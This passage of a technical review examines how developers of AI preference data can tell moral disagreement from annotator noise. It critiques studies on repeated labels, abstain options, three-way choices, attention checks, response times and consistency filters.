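If the order is fixed, left-clickers look like consistent supporters of whichever response is on the left. Shuffling once per annotator gives the most misleading result, because the pool then looks like two equal camps with no noise. If the order is reshuffled at every showing, left-clickers choose randomly with respect to content, and the formula gives the right answer. Reversing the order at the second showing exposes left-clickers most efficiently, because they contradict themselves every time, but it also makes the two answers depend on each other, so the formula understates tau.

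Even a perfect estimate of tau would not show that a disagreement is moral. Saravanan and colleagues say that stable differences may come from values or from nuisances such as different readings of the task. An annotator who always prefers the longer answer adds to tau in the same way as one who always sides with the teaching of her church. Conversely, an annotator who is torn over assisted dying and weighs different considerations each time adds little to tau, although she may have thought harder than anyone else in the pool. High tau on an item is therefore a reason to ask annotators why they chose as they did.

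### How many repeats a question needs

Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how much data would guarantee that a developer sorts every question correctly by whether its tau and alpha exceed chosen thresholds, which they use to decide between averaging, personalizing and asking again. The margin is the smallest distance between any question's true values and the thresholds. For Q questions and an allowed probability of error δ, it is enough to collect

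(32 / margin²) × ln(6Q/δ) repeat pairs per question.

With 100 questions, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of any mistake, the logarithm is about 9.4 and the formula gives about 30,000 repeat pairs per question. The corresponding formulas give about 120,000 ordinary votes and 1,900 labels with an abstain button per question. All 100 questions together would need three million repeat pairs, about thirteen times the number of comparisons in Community Alignment.

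These numbers are sufficient but far larger than necessary. They come from an inequality that allows for the worst possible distribution, and the proof requires twice the precision that the decision needs, which alone quadruples the sample. An ordinary normal approximation suggests that, given plenty of ordinary votes, estimating tau within 0.1 takes about 400 pairs for a single question, or about 1,200 pairs per question for all 100 at once. That is still more than almost any developer would pay for.

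Saravanan and colleagues ran simulations with 512 ordinary votes per question and at most 64 repeat pairs and 64 labels with an abstain button. They report that combining repeats and abstentions reliably recovered the right decision, while using either alone confused some cases. The margin in those simulations was 0.13. With 64 pairs, the standard error of tau is still about 0.12, so a question whose true tau was 0.02 would cross their threshold of 0.15 roughly one time in seven. That error rate may be tolerable for choosing which questions to investigate, but crossing the threshold is a poor basis for declaring that a particular question divides two communities.

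It makes more sense to pool questions. Thirty repeat pairs on each of 100 moral questions give 3,000 pairs, enough to estimate the questions' average tau to within about 0.04. The estimate is somewhat less precise if the same annotators supply many of the pairs. A developer could then learn whether moral questions divide people more persistently than style questions, but not which moral questions do. The simple estimate of tau is also biased downward, because squaring a noisy estimate of mu overestimates mu squared on average. With only ten ordinary votes per question, the estimate of tau can be too low by 0.1. An easy correction removes this bias, as does comparing pairs of different annotators directly.

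### What the abstain buttons should offer

Saravanan and colleagues split the zero, or "no preference", answer into ties and cases where the responses cannot be compared. They found that a single button for both measures only their sum, while separate buttons measure the share of each. For preference labels, at least three options seem worth separating.

"Equal" is a judgement about the pair, and a developer can use it directly in training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) does so with the Davidson model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a tie as a third outcome. "Both unacceptable" records an objection to both responses, which Bradley-Terry scores leave out. "Cannot judge" describes the annotator, who may not know the subject, understand the language or have a view.

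A rater may find both answers on assisted dying unacceptable and still think one is much worse. A form that offers "both unacceptable" as an alternative to choosing would lose that preference. It seems better to ask separately which response is better, with "equal" and "cannot judge" among the options, and whether either response is acceptable.

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "no opinion" option, since people with real opinions may choose it to avoid the work of answering. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys and found that the option attracted people with the least education most strongly. It reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality, and many survey organizations now leave it out. Berinsky found that on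 controversial subjects such as racial integration, a "don't know" option also lets people conceal socially unacceptable views. An annotator with an unpopular moral view might use "cannot judge" for the same purpose.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, reopened the question with an online experiment on 4,810 Americans. They asked everyone for a position on eight policies, from abortion to capital gains tax, and offered a random half a "don't know" option. Offering it changed overall support on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points. People who took a side despite having the option were more confident in their answers. One participant, who was later asked about the estate tax without the option, wrote to complain that the answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

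The larger effects were on differences between groups and appeared on less familiar issues. The likely cause is that people without a view guess when forced to choose, which can distort comparisons between communities. Suppose that in each of two communities, 70% of the people with a view favour response A. In one, everybody has a view. In the other, half have no view and guess at random, so A receives only 60% of the votes. The forced choice creates a ten-point gap even though people with a view are split the same way in both communities.

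The two findings conflict less than they appear to. On familiar questions, a "cannot judge" button probably changes the balance of answers very little and loses some data. On unfamiliar questions, leaving the button out adds guesses, especially in communities that know the subject less well. Unlike respondents to these surveys, annotators paid by the item have a reason to press whichever button is quickest. Asking for a brief reason after every abstention would remove much of the time saved by abstaining. A developer could also repeat the experiment with annotators by giving a random half of them the extra buttons and checking whether the balance between A and B changes.

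Surveys that put a money value on public goods have long had to separate objection from indifference. When asked how much they would pay for a cleaner river, some people answer zero because it is worth nothing to them. Others care a great deal but answer zero because they think the polluter should pay, or because they refuse to put a price on nature. Economists call the second kind a protest answer and usually identify it by asking people why they answered zero. They often exclude protest answers from the estimate, which is harmless only if the protesters would otherwise have answered like everyone else.

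That condition is unlikely to hold when one community objects to both responses. Suppose four of ten annotators share a religious outlook and choose "both unacceptable", while the other six split four to two for A. If the developer drops the abstentions, A appears to have two-thirds support, although six of the ten annotators did not choose it. Asking abstainers for a reason would at least separate "an assistant shouldn't take sides on this" from "both answers get the law wrong", and the developer could use either reason to write better responses.

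Repeating items with the abstain buttons in place also shows whether a 40% abstention rate comes from four people in ten who always abstain or from everyone abstaining now and then. If the same people always abstain, 40% of annotators will abstain at both showings, but if everyone abstains independently with the same probability, only 16% will. Saravanan and colleagues show that such data can reveal whether people who abstain more often lean towards one response when they do choose.

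### Choosing among three responses

Even when annotators are attentive and have settled views, a mild preference and a strong one can produce the same vote between two responses. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) describe a population in which a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, yet direct preference optimization favours medium ones because they win just over half of their comparisons. The researchers prove that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences. An approximate correction is possible if each label comes with another from the same user.

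*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) offers a different remedy that needs only one label from each person. It assumes that each annotator scores a response by adding up its features, such as relevance or style, with personal weights, and that a developer wants to know how these weights vary across the population. Suppose half the population has certain weights and the other half has exactly the opposite ones. The two halves then have equal and opposite preferences between any two responses, so every comparison comes out at 50%. The result is the same whether the weights are large, small or zero, however many annotators are added.

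A choice among three responses can distinguish disagreement from random clicking when pairwise votes can't. Suppose answers on assisted dying differ only in how far they defer to the patient, with A at +1, B at −1 and a balanced answer C at 0. Half the annotators have a weight of 2 on this feature and half have −2. Votes on each pair still split evenly. But when annotators pick one of the three, A and B each receive about 44% of the choices and C about 12%, because few people on either side like the middle answer best. C would receive about 24% with weights of 1 and −1, and a third if everyone clicked at random.

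This doesn't contradict the theorem about anonymous votes, which covers choices between two responses and assumes nothing about how people score them. The three-way result requires that choices follow the extended Bradley-Terry formula, that the features vary enough from item to item, and that an annotator's weights be independent of the items she sees. The last condition would fail in a dataset like PRISM, where people wrote their own prompts. Also, a random clicker looks the same as a careful annotator who judges by something the features leave out, because both appear to put zero weight on every feature.

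Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each annotator made a single choice between phrases describing a person. The method sorts annotators into types while training a model for each type. When annotators chose between two phrases, the best models for the two opposed personalities predicted their preferences 52% and 55% of the time. With three phrases, both figures rose to 58%, while accuracy for the third personality fell from 65% to 63%. Models trained with the true types and much more data reached 76% and 77% on the opposed pair, so adding a third phrase closed only a small part of the gap in accuracy.

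The phrase "ternary preferences" in their subtitle means choices among three responses. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, uses the same phrase for the verdicts better, worse and equal on a single pair. Adding an "equal" button to a two-response form therefore does not meet the three-way theorem's condition. Community Alignment offers enough alternatives because its annotators picked the best of four responses, as long as developers keep each choice together with all the responses the annotator rejected.

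## Asking the same annotator twice

Asking someone the same question twice requires much less theory than modelling a choice among three responses, but a changed answer can mean several things.

### Four ways to ask again

Ghafouri and colleagues define four tests. Temporal consistency means giving the same answer to the same item later. Framing consistency means giving the same answer when the wording changes but the content doesn't. Order consistency means choosing the same response after the two swap places. An annotator's score on each of these three tests is the share of repeated items on which her answers match. If she rates responses on a 100-point scale, two scores within, say, 15 points of each other count as a match. Cross-item consistency is the correlation between her answers to different items that involve the same value, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment and a patient's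 right to ask for a lethal dose.

They link each failure to a type of label. Low temporal consistency suggests non-attitudes, low framing consistency suggests constructed preferences, and low order consistency suggests satisficing. Low cross-item consistency suggests that the annotator either has no position or has a real one that hasn't settled. In practice the links are looser. Rewording a question also means asking it again, so someone who clicks at random fails the framing test too. To isolate the effect of wording, a developer has to compare reworded items with exact repeats. The cross-item test depends on the researcher's view of which items belong together. For example, many thoughtful people accept refusing treatment but reject assisted dying, because they think killing differs from letting die.

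Simple arithmetic gives the expected share of matching answers for five imaginary annotators who choose between two responses. The responses appear in the same order except in the test that reverses it.

| Annotator | Same item later | Reworded | Order reversed | Related items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a firm view | 100% | 100% | 100% | Usually coherent |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | No relation |
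| Always clicks on the left | 100% | 100% | 0% | No relation |
| Always reads "helpful" as "comforting" | 100% | 100%, unless the new wording corrects her | 100% | Coherent |
| Leans one way, choosing that response 70% of the time | 58% | 58% | 58% | Weak relation |

When the order is reversed, a score far below 50% is hard to explain except by a habit of clicking on one side. The 58% in the last row is the chance that the annotator follows her leaning both times or neither time (0.7² + 0.3²). Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items between each item and its repeat. With 20 repeats, someone clicking at random still has about a 6% chance of matching her earlier answers 14 times or more. Hundreds of repeats would be needed to tell her reliably from someone with a real but mild leaning.

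### Identical answers in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM. They used a small embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. They collected pairs of texts that the same annotator had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.90, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within annotators. They report that 136 of the 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent.

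Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 136 pairs more closely and found that 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the rest, the annotator had rated two different answers, so 19.9% isn't the rate at which people contradict themselves about the same answer. Kirk and colleagues explain that PRISM participants saw up to four models' answers to each opening prompt and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Someone who gives one answer 80 and another 40 has expressed a preference, as the task asked.

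In a robustness check at the same threshold of 0.90, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent, which makes the figure of 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 even harder to interpret. The other PRISM figures in their main results fit the larger count better. They report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs and that scores differed by 23.7 points on average. If only 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, those 136 would have to differ by more than 60 points on average to produce the 23.7-point average, even if every other pair fell just one point short of the criterion. The larger count probably consists mainly of different answers to the same prompt, since four opening answers in each of 8,011 conversations would yield about 48,000 such pairs. The claim that the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent may therefore largely reflect people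 liking some answers more than others.

The clearest evidence comes from the 44 inconsistent pairs with the same prompt, response and model. Their scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the pairs by hand into their four types.

| Classification | Pairs | Average difference | Content |
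|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | 18 generic, 7 factual |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | 6 subjective, 4 writing or similar tasks, 3 value-laden, 1 factual |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | 4 subjective |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | 22.0 | 1 value-laden |

Ghafouri and colleagues used the kind of content to help classify each pair, so the close match between content and classification is not independent support for the taxonomy, though they cite it as support. They also selected the 44 pairs because the scores differed, so the pairs cannot show how often people contradict themselves. Only four pairs concerned value-laden content, the kind that matters most for disagreement between communities.

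Some of these may not be repeats over time. After the opening turn, PRISM displayed two responses sampled from the same model, which were sometimes identical. In one published example, the annotator thanked the model and gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply, which mentioned tips on investing. A reply that specific very likely appeared twice on one screen. Four of the nine published PRISM examples, including the greeting, contain a score of exactly 50, which is also consistent with a slider left near its midpoint.

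### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The second dataset comes from *PLURIHARMS* (2026), for which Li, Mire and colleagues wanted prompts that people would disagree about. They had a language model write 11 versions, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, of each of 5,692 seed prompts. They then used a search algorithm to pick 150, most of them borderline and no more than two from the same seed. A hundred Americans rated all 150 from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful and accurate answer would be. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and one about trafficking children marked the top.

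No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.70. This gave them seven pairs of prompts and 673 cases in which an annotator had rated both prompts in a pair. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 cases, or 35.7%.

A high embedding similarity score is weak evidence that two texts mean the same thing. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a larger embedding model's similarity scores correlated only moderately (0.417) with people's judgements of shared meaning. A further reason for caution with PluriHarms is that Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts on the same topic to differ in harm.

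Ghafouri and colleagues dealt with this by reading the pairs. They judged three pairs to be equivalent and four to have one prompt more harmful than the other. On the four unequal pairs, about 106 of the 392 cases showed a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction, and they classified these as consistent. The 35.7% still includes these cases as inconsistent, so it greatly overstates the problem.

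The three equivalent pairs give a better estimate. In 16.7% of the 281 cases, the scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Equivalent pair | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

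One annotator gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to framing, but the averages support this only for the reactor pair, where the change of wording moved the group average by about 15 points. Even there, one version mentions ignoring alarms and a rapid increase in reactivity. On the app pair, more than a fifth of annotators changed their score by over 30 points, but they moved in both directions, so the average hardly changed. This looks more like individual instability or different readings than a shared response to particular words. Without repeats of the same prompt, we can't tell how much of the 16.7% would have appeared with the wording unchanged.

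On the four unequal pairs, scores went the wrong way by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for prolonged abuse with injuries. It is hard to imagine a moral outlook that would produce those scores, though a single researcher decided which prompt in each pair was worse. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, two of whom (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points between equivalent wordings.

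### Do inconsistent annotators see less harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues' main finding is that less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. They split the PluriHarms annotators at the median of an inconsistency measure, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average. The correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. They conclude that treating all annotators alike gives unstable, permissive judgements too much influence.

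The measure behind this result involves neither repeats nor rewordings. Three language models assigned the prompts to 36 harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and Ghafouri and colleagues kept the assignments on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme in which she had rated at least five prompts, they then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of her scores drawn at random.

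A ratio well below 1 means the annotator gave more similar scores to prompts on the same theme than to randomly selected prompts. A ratio near 1 means her scores varied about as much within a theme as across random prompts, which the paper interprets as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

The prompts within a theme differ in severity by design, so a careful annotator may well score them differently. For example, two people might rate five prompts on self-harm and five on office politics, with each set ranging from mild to severe.

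| | Self-harm | Office politics | Average score | Ratio, averaged over themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 57 | 0.10 |
| Permissive annotator | 0, 20, 40, 70, 100 | 0, 0, 10, 20, 30 | 29 | 0.80 |

The permissive and strict annotators would each repeat their own scores exactly tomorrow, and both give higher scores to more severe prompts. The permissive annotator's ratio is eight times as high because she objects to particular requests about self-harm, while the strict annotator objects to the whole topic. A filter on this ratio would remove the permissive annotator because of her outlook.

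The scale's upper limit adds to the problem. Scores between 0 and 100 with an average of m cannot have a variance above m(100 − m), which is 2,500 for an average of 50 and 900 for an average of 90. Dividing by a random baseline corrects for this when an annotator scores everything high, because her baseline shrinks too, but not when her scores cluster near 100 only on grave topics, like those of the strict annotator here. Such clustering does occur, and Li and colleagues report an average of 92 for three clearly harmful control prompts. But an annotator who scores a whole theme near zero also gets a low ratio, which weakens the correlation. It is therefore unclear how much of the −0.65 comes from the limits of the scale.

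Ordinary noise could produce a shift in the same direction. If the right score for a prompt is 90, a random score will be too low about nine times in ten. On a scale with two ends, careless answers pull high averages down and low averages up.

So the 13-point gap could reflect noise, outlook or the measure itself. Li and colleagues provide some evidence for outlook. In their data, men, liberals and more educated people gave somewhat lower harm ratings, while people who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ones. But these traits and the psychological measures explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with their interactions. More persuasively, GPT-4.1 predicted 50 of a person's ratings with an average error of about 20 points when shown that person's other 100, compared with 25 when shown the group's average ratings. This suggests that people's departures from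 the average carry over to new prompts, which random clicks would not, though a habit of using only part of the scale would too. A good test would be to run this prediction separately for the consistent and inconsistent halves, because it would be hard to call the inconsistent half's ratings noise if they were just as predictable.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that annotators' race, gender, age, education, income, politics and religion predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio. The filter is therefore less likely to remove a recognizable demographic group, but these traits also explain so little of the ratings themselves that they could easily miss a shared permissive outlook. Of the variation their model left unexplained, only about a tenth was between annotators, and about half was between themes. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a stable personal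 trait, which is a strong reason not to exclude people because of it.

The effects of filtering are also smaller than the reported figures suggest. The 13.19-point gap is between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the pool's average by only about 6.6 points. To study majority labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing from the consistent half changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing from the inconsistent half changed 11. The reported 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, but a developer who filters out the inconsistent half would see only the first 17 changes. Dropping a random half of the annotators would have shown how many labels flip just because the prompts are borderline.

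### How often people repeat a choice

A few direct measurements exist for pairwise choices, the task most developers use. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

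| Original choice | Same side after three days | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

A move to "about the same" counted as a change, so these figures show less agreement than a forced choice would have. With ten people and 75 comparisons, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies, and the difference between the two strengths could be due to chance. The researchers still tested their reward model only on pairs where one answer was much better, which gives a cleaner test but discards the mild preferences. Those mild preferences may well contain information, because 58.6% is almost exactly the agreement that the imaginary annotator with a 70% leaning would produce.

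In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study on a moral question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the facts shuffled each time. The 404 people analysed had completed at least three sessions within two weeks and passed every attention check.

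On average, they departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. These rates aren't directly comparable to the 68% agreement after three days, because someone who gives her usual answer 80% of the time will match herself on only 68% of pairs of showings (0.8² + 0.2²). Someone who answered six times by flipping a coin would depart from her more common answer only about a third of the time, rather than half, so 20% is closer to random than it looks.

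People changed their answers least when nearly all the facts favoured one patient and more often when different facts favoured different patients. They also changed their answers more often if they considered more facts or thought for longer. Ratings that don't involve a preference can be steadier. When Qiu and colleagues asked eight people to judge how similar two texts were and repeated some pairs in reverse order, 16 to 19 of 24 ratings were identical, depending on the question, and none moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. The repeats came within the same round, though, so people may have remembered their earlier ratings.

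Repeated choices don't show whether a person changed her mind for a reason. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer would want to keep their later answers, or they may have grown tired, in which case the developer would want the earlier ones. The timing of the repeats can help a little. An earlier kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), repeated choices both within and between sessions. If people contradict themselves as often within an hour as across a week, few have changed their minds in between, but if contradictions become more common with time, some probably have.

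### Is it all inattention?

A sceptic could say that all these people were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists despite attention checks and that it varies with content, but these two arguments are not equally strong.

Passing all three of PluriHarms' checks is weak evidence of engagement, because someone who stopped reading on a fifth of the items would still do so at least half the time. How often scores differed widely also depended on the prompts, which is more convincing evidence. Only 5% of annotators gave very different scores to the two harmless prompts about Goldman Sachs, although a random click there would usually land more than 30 points from the typical score of 6. If random clicking were equally common on every prompt, it would produce about 5% on the app and reactor pairs too, but the actual figures were 22% and 24%. Careless clicking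 at a constant rate therefore accounts for perhaps a quarter of the large differences on those pairs. People may skim a technical prompt more than a simple one, and Ghafouri and colleagues cannot rule that out.

The kidney study also suggests that haste wasn't the main cause, because longer deliberation went with slightly more change in answers. However, participants who changed both their answers and the weight they gave to different facts answered faster than those who changed only their answers. The reply is weak for PRISM. An annotator who scores one greeting at 10, 50 and 100 may have no preference about greetings, or may have dragged the slider without looking, and we can't tell which from the scores.

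### What steady answers can hide

Consistent labels can still be invalid. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" can pass every test in the first table. One who always picks the left response will give the same answers on repeated and reworded items as long as the order stays fixed. One who pastes each item into a chatbot may look more reliable than any other annotator.

For that reason, Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, suggests treating unusually stable labels as a warning sign. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels, then repeated the task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the expert's labels on different attempts was only 0.17 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three families of language models scored 0.50 to 0.85 on the same task. The comparison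 is weak evidence because the models repeated the task almost immediately and there was only one human. But the expert had invented the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with the categories cannot explain the changes.

Low consistency can also come from honest ambivalence, so a developer who filters for consistency could remove one side of a moral disagreement in the name of data quality. One community may hold that ending a life is never permissible, while another weighs suffering, consent and pressure from relatives in each case. Members of the first would repeat their answers almost perfectly. If members of the second favoured one response 70% of the time on close questions, a rule requiring 16 matches in 20 repeats would exclude more than 95% of them, and the remaining annotators would be very consistent. In the kidney study, people who took more considerations into account gave less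 stable answers, so this is a realistic risk.

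## Attention checks, response times and answer patterns

Filtering for consistency means judging annotators by what they chose, and some moral outlooks produce more consistent choices than others. Developers can instead look for evidence that an annotator read the item, such as whether she followed an instruction in the text, how long she took and where on the screen she clicked. Most of these signs wrongly flag some groups more often than others, even though they seem neutral between opinions.

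### Questions with a known answer

Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2015), in *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents*, describe a survey question that asks for people's favourite colours, after a paragraph telling them to select both red and green whatever their preferences. Only about 60% to 70% of respondents passed checks like this. Those who failed were also less likely to notice when an answer scale was reversed, which made their political views look incoherent. Shorter checks tell people to tick a particular box, or ask whether they agree that they were born on 30 February.

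Attentive people sometimes fail attention checks. Rettig and Blom (2024) explain in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths* that some take an impossible statement as a figure of speech, some skip instructions they don't think they need, and a few deliberately refuse to comply. Inattentive people can also pass by luck. On a form with two buttons, someone clicking at random has a one-in-eight chance of passing three checks.

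More checks help only if the developer allows some failures. Suppose an attentive annotator fails one check in 20 on average. A rule that disqualified anyone who failed even one of 20 checks would remove her 64% of the time. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, only about three in a thousand such annotators would fail, and fewer than one in a hundred random clickers would pass.

The natural attention check for preference labels is a pair of responses in which one gets a plain fact wrong. The fact has to be uncontroversial, because a check with a "known answer" about assisted dying would only measure whether the annotator agrees with whoever wrote it.

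Another check shows the annotator the same response twice. If the form has an "equal" button, an annotator who reads both copies should press it. Without that button, there is no right answer, but someone who picks the left copy nearly every time is probably clicking by habit. A single odd answer means little, because a careful annotator may assume the copies differ somewhere and pick one to be safe.

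### Who fails the checks

Rettig and Blom asked 4,026 members of a German survey panel about leaving the European Union, and hid an instruction in the introduction to click on a logo instead of answering. The introduction ranged from 58 to 347 words. With the shortest text, 79.4% clicked on the logo, but with the longest only 41.1% did. Two chatbot responses can easily total more than 347 words, so a developer should expect that many annotators won't read both to the end.

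Women's odds of passing the attention check were about 1.4 times men's, and highly educated people's odds were about twice those of the least educated. Older people also passed more often than the youngest. Removing everyone who failed would have cut the share of respondents with low education from 15.5% to 13.2%. Berinsky and colleagues also found that women and older people were more likely to pass, and that Black respondents were less likely to.

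Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues (2019), in *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents*, found that young and less educated people failed attention checks more often. Those who failed answered faster, made less consistent choices and reported more non-attitudes. Alvarez and colleagues concluded that ignoring inattention distorts estimates of political attitudes and behaviour, so keeping everyone can also bias results.

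Suppose two equally large communities hold opposite views on assisted dying, and 80% of one but 60% of the other pass an attention check. Dropping those who fail turns an even split into a 57–43 split. Giving the second community's remaining labels more weight would restore the balance, as long as its members who passed think like those who failed. Berinsky and colleagues recommend publishing results for both attentive and inattentive respondents, which at least lets readers see how much the exclusion changes the results.

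Passing a check is weak evidence of good faith. In a study of 62,639 people, Pew Research Center identified "bogus" respondents by other signs, such as nonsensical written answers, repeat participation or approving of everything they were asked about. Of these respondents, 84% passed an attention check, 87% took a plausible amount of time, and 76% did both. Many seemed to be trying hard to give acceptable answers. In the sample from a crowdsourcing site, bogus respondents took a median of 701 seconds, compared with 489 for the others.

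### Fast readers and firm convictions

A minimum response time can be absolute, such as a number of milliseconds per word, or relative to other people's times. Pew flagged anyone who finished in under three minutes when the median was seven. Rettig and Blom compared a common absolute minimum of 300 milliseconds per word with their logo check. The two methods agreed on 82.9% of respondents. Another 10.2% were faster than the minimum but found the check's hidden instruction, and 6.9% took long enough but missed it.

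The limit therefore wrongly flagged about one in six of the people who had read the text. Highly educated people made up 43.8% of those wrongly flagged, compared with 33.2% of the whole sample. People with low education were overrepresented among those who took long enough without reading. These errors offset each other, so the people who met the time limit had almost the same mix of education as the full sample. A developer who checked only that mix would conclude that the limit was fair. The error rate may be a little lower on ordinary items, because people who clicked on the logo didn't spend time answering the question.

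A quick choice may also come from a strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites psychological experiments in which people decided faster when they preferred one option more strongly, and proposes using response times to train reward models on fewer labels. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option or the other and answers when the balance reaches a threshold. A strong preference moves the balance to the threshold sooner.

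In the simplest version of this model, choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If L is the preferred response's lead in points, the average decision time, as a share of the time taken by someone who likes both responses equally, is

tanh(L/2) / (L/2), where tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)).

| Lead in points | Chance of choosing the preferred response | Relative decision time |
|---|---|---|
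| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 48% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |

A careless annotator, by contrast, is fast because she sets a low threshold and answers on little evidence. Halving her threshold cuts her response time to a quarter when she likes both responses equally. It also makes her follow her preferences less often, for example 73% of the time instead of 88%. A single fast answer could come from either a convinced or a careless annotator, but over many items the convinced annotator's fast choices follow the content much more closely.

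The model describes only the decision, not the reading, which takes most of the time when the two responses are long. But an annotator with a firm rule may find a sentence she objects to in the first paragraph and stop there. When annotators who apply a rule disagree with annotators who weigh each case, a strict minimum response time would tend to remove those who apply a rule, and a consistency filter would tend to remove those who weigh each case.

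### One label throughout

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters from the smaller part of DICES for problems such as suspicious speed or uniform labels. They selected these raters by hand after all the rating was finished. Comparing times was reasonable because everyone had rated the same 350 conversations, but others cannot easily reproduce a manual judgement or check it for bias.

If a rater gives every conversation the same label, whether that suggests carelessness depends partly on the mix of conversations. Experts considered more than 40% of the 350 conversations benign, and most of those were banter, so it is hard to imagine a rater sincerely judging all 350 unsafe. Labelling them all safe is weaker evidence of carelessness, because the rater might believe that a chatbot's words can't harm anybody.

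In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) looked for carelessness that develops over time. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for unclear cases. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 tweets to 1.7–1.9, and the increase was consistent for two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot" labelling.

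However, attentive annotators also produce runs of the same label. If tweets arrive in random order and the three main labels occur as often as in the final dataset, runs would average about 1.6 tweets. An annotator who had almost stopped using "positive" would average about 1.9, even if they read every tweet carefully. Abdulmumin and colleagues also counted runs of five or more, but an attentive annotator would produce about eight of these in every 500 tweets. The growth in run length could reflect fatigue or a modest change in how the students used the labels.

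Labelling speed was even less informative in the study by Abdulmumin and colleagues. The typical gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but labelling sped up most early on, while agreement was still high. Agreement was highest, at 0.98, when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, and only 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The students were supposed to work separately, so near-perfect agreement on tweets they labelled at the same time may be a reason to ask whether they were talking to each other.

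Developers can run a cleaner test on preference labels by randomizing which response appears on the left. An attentive annotator should then choose each side about equally often, whatever her values. Among attentive annotators who label 500 pairs each, nearly four in ten will at some point choose the same side ten times in a row by chance. Fewer than one in a thousand will do so 20 times in a row, so a threshold near 20 would rarely flag an attentive person.

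### Careless users of chatbots

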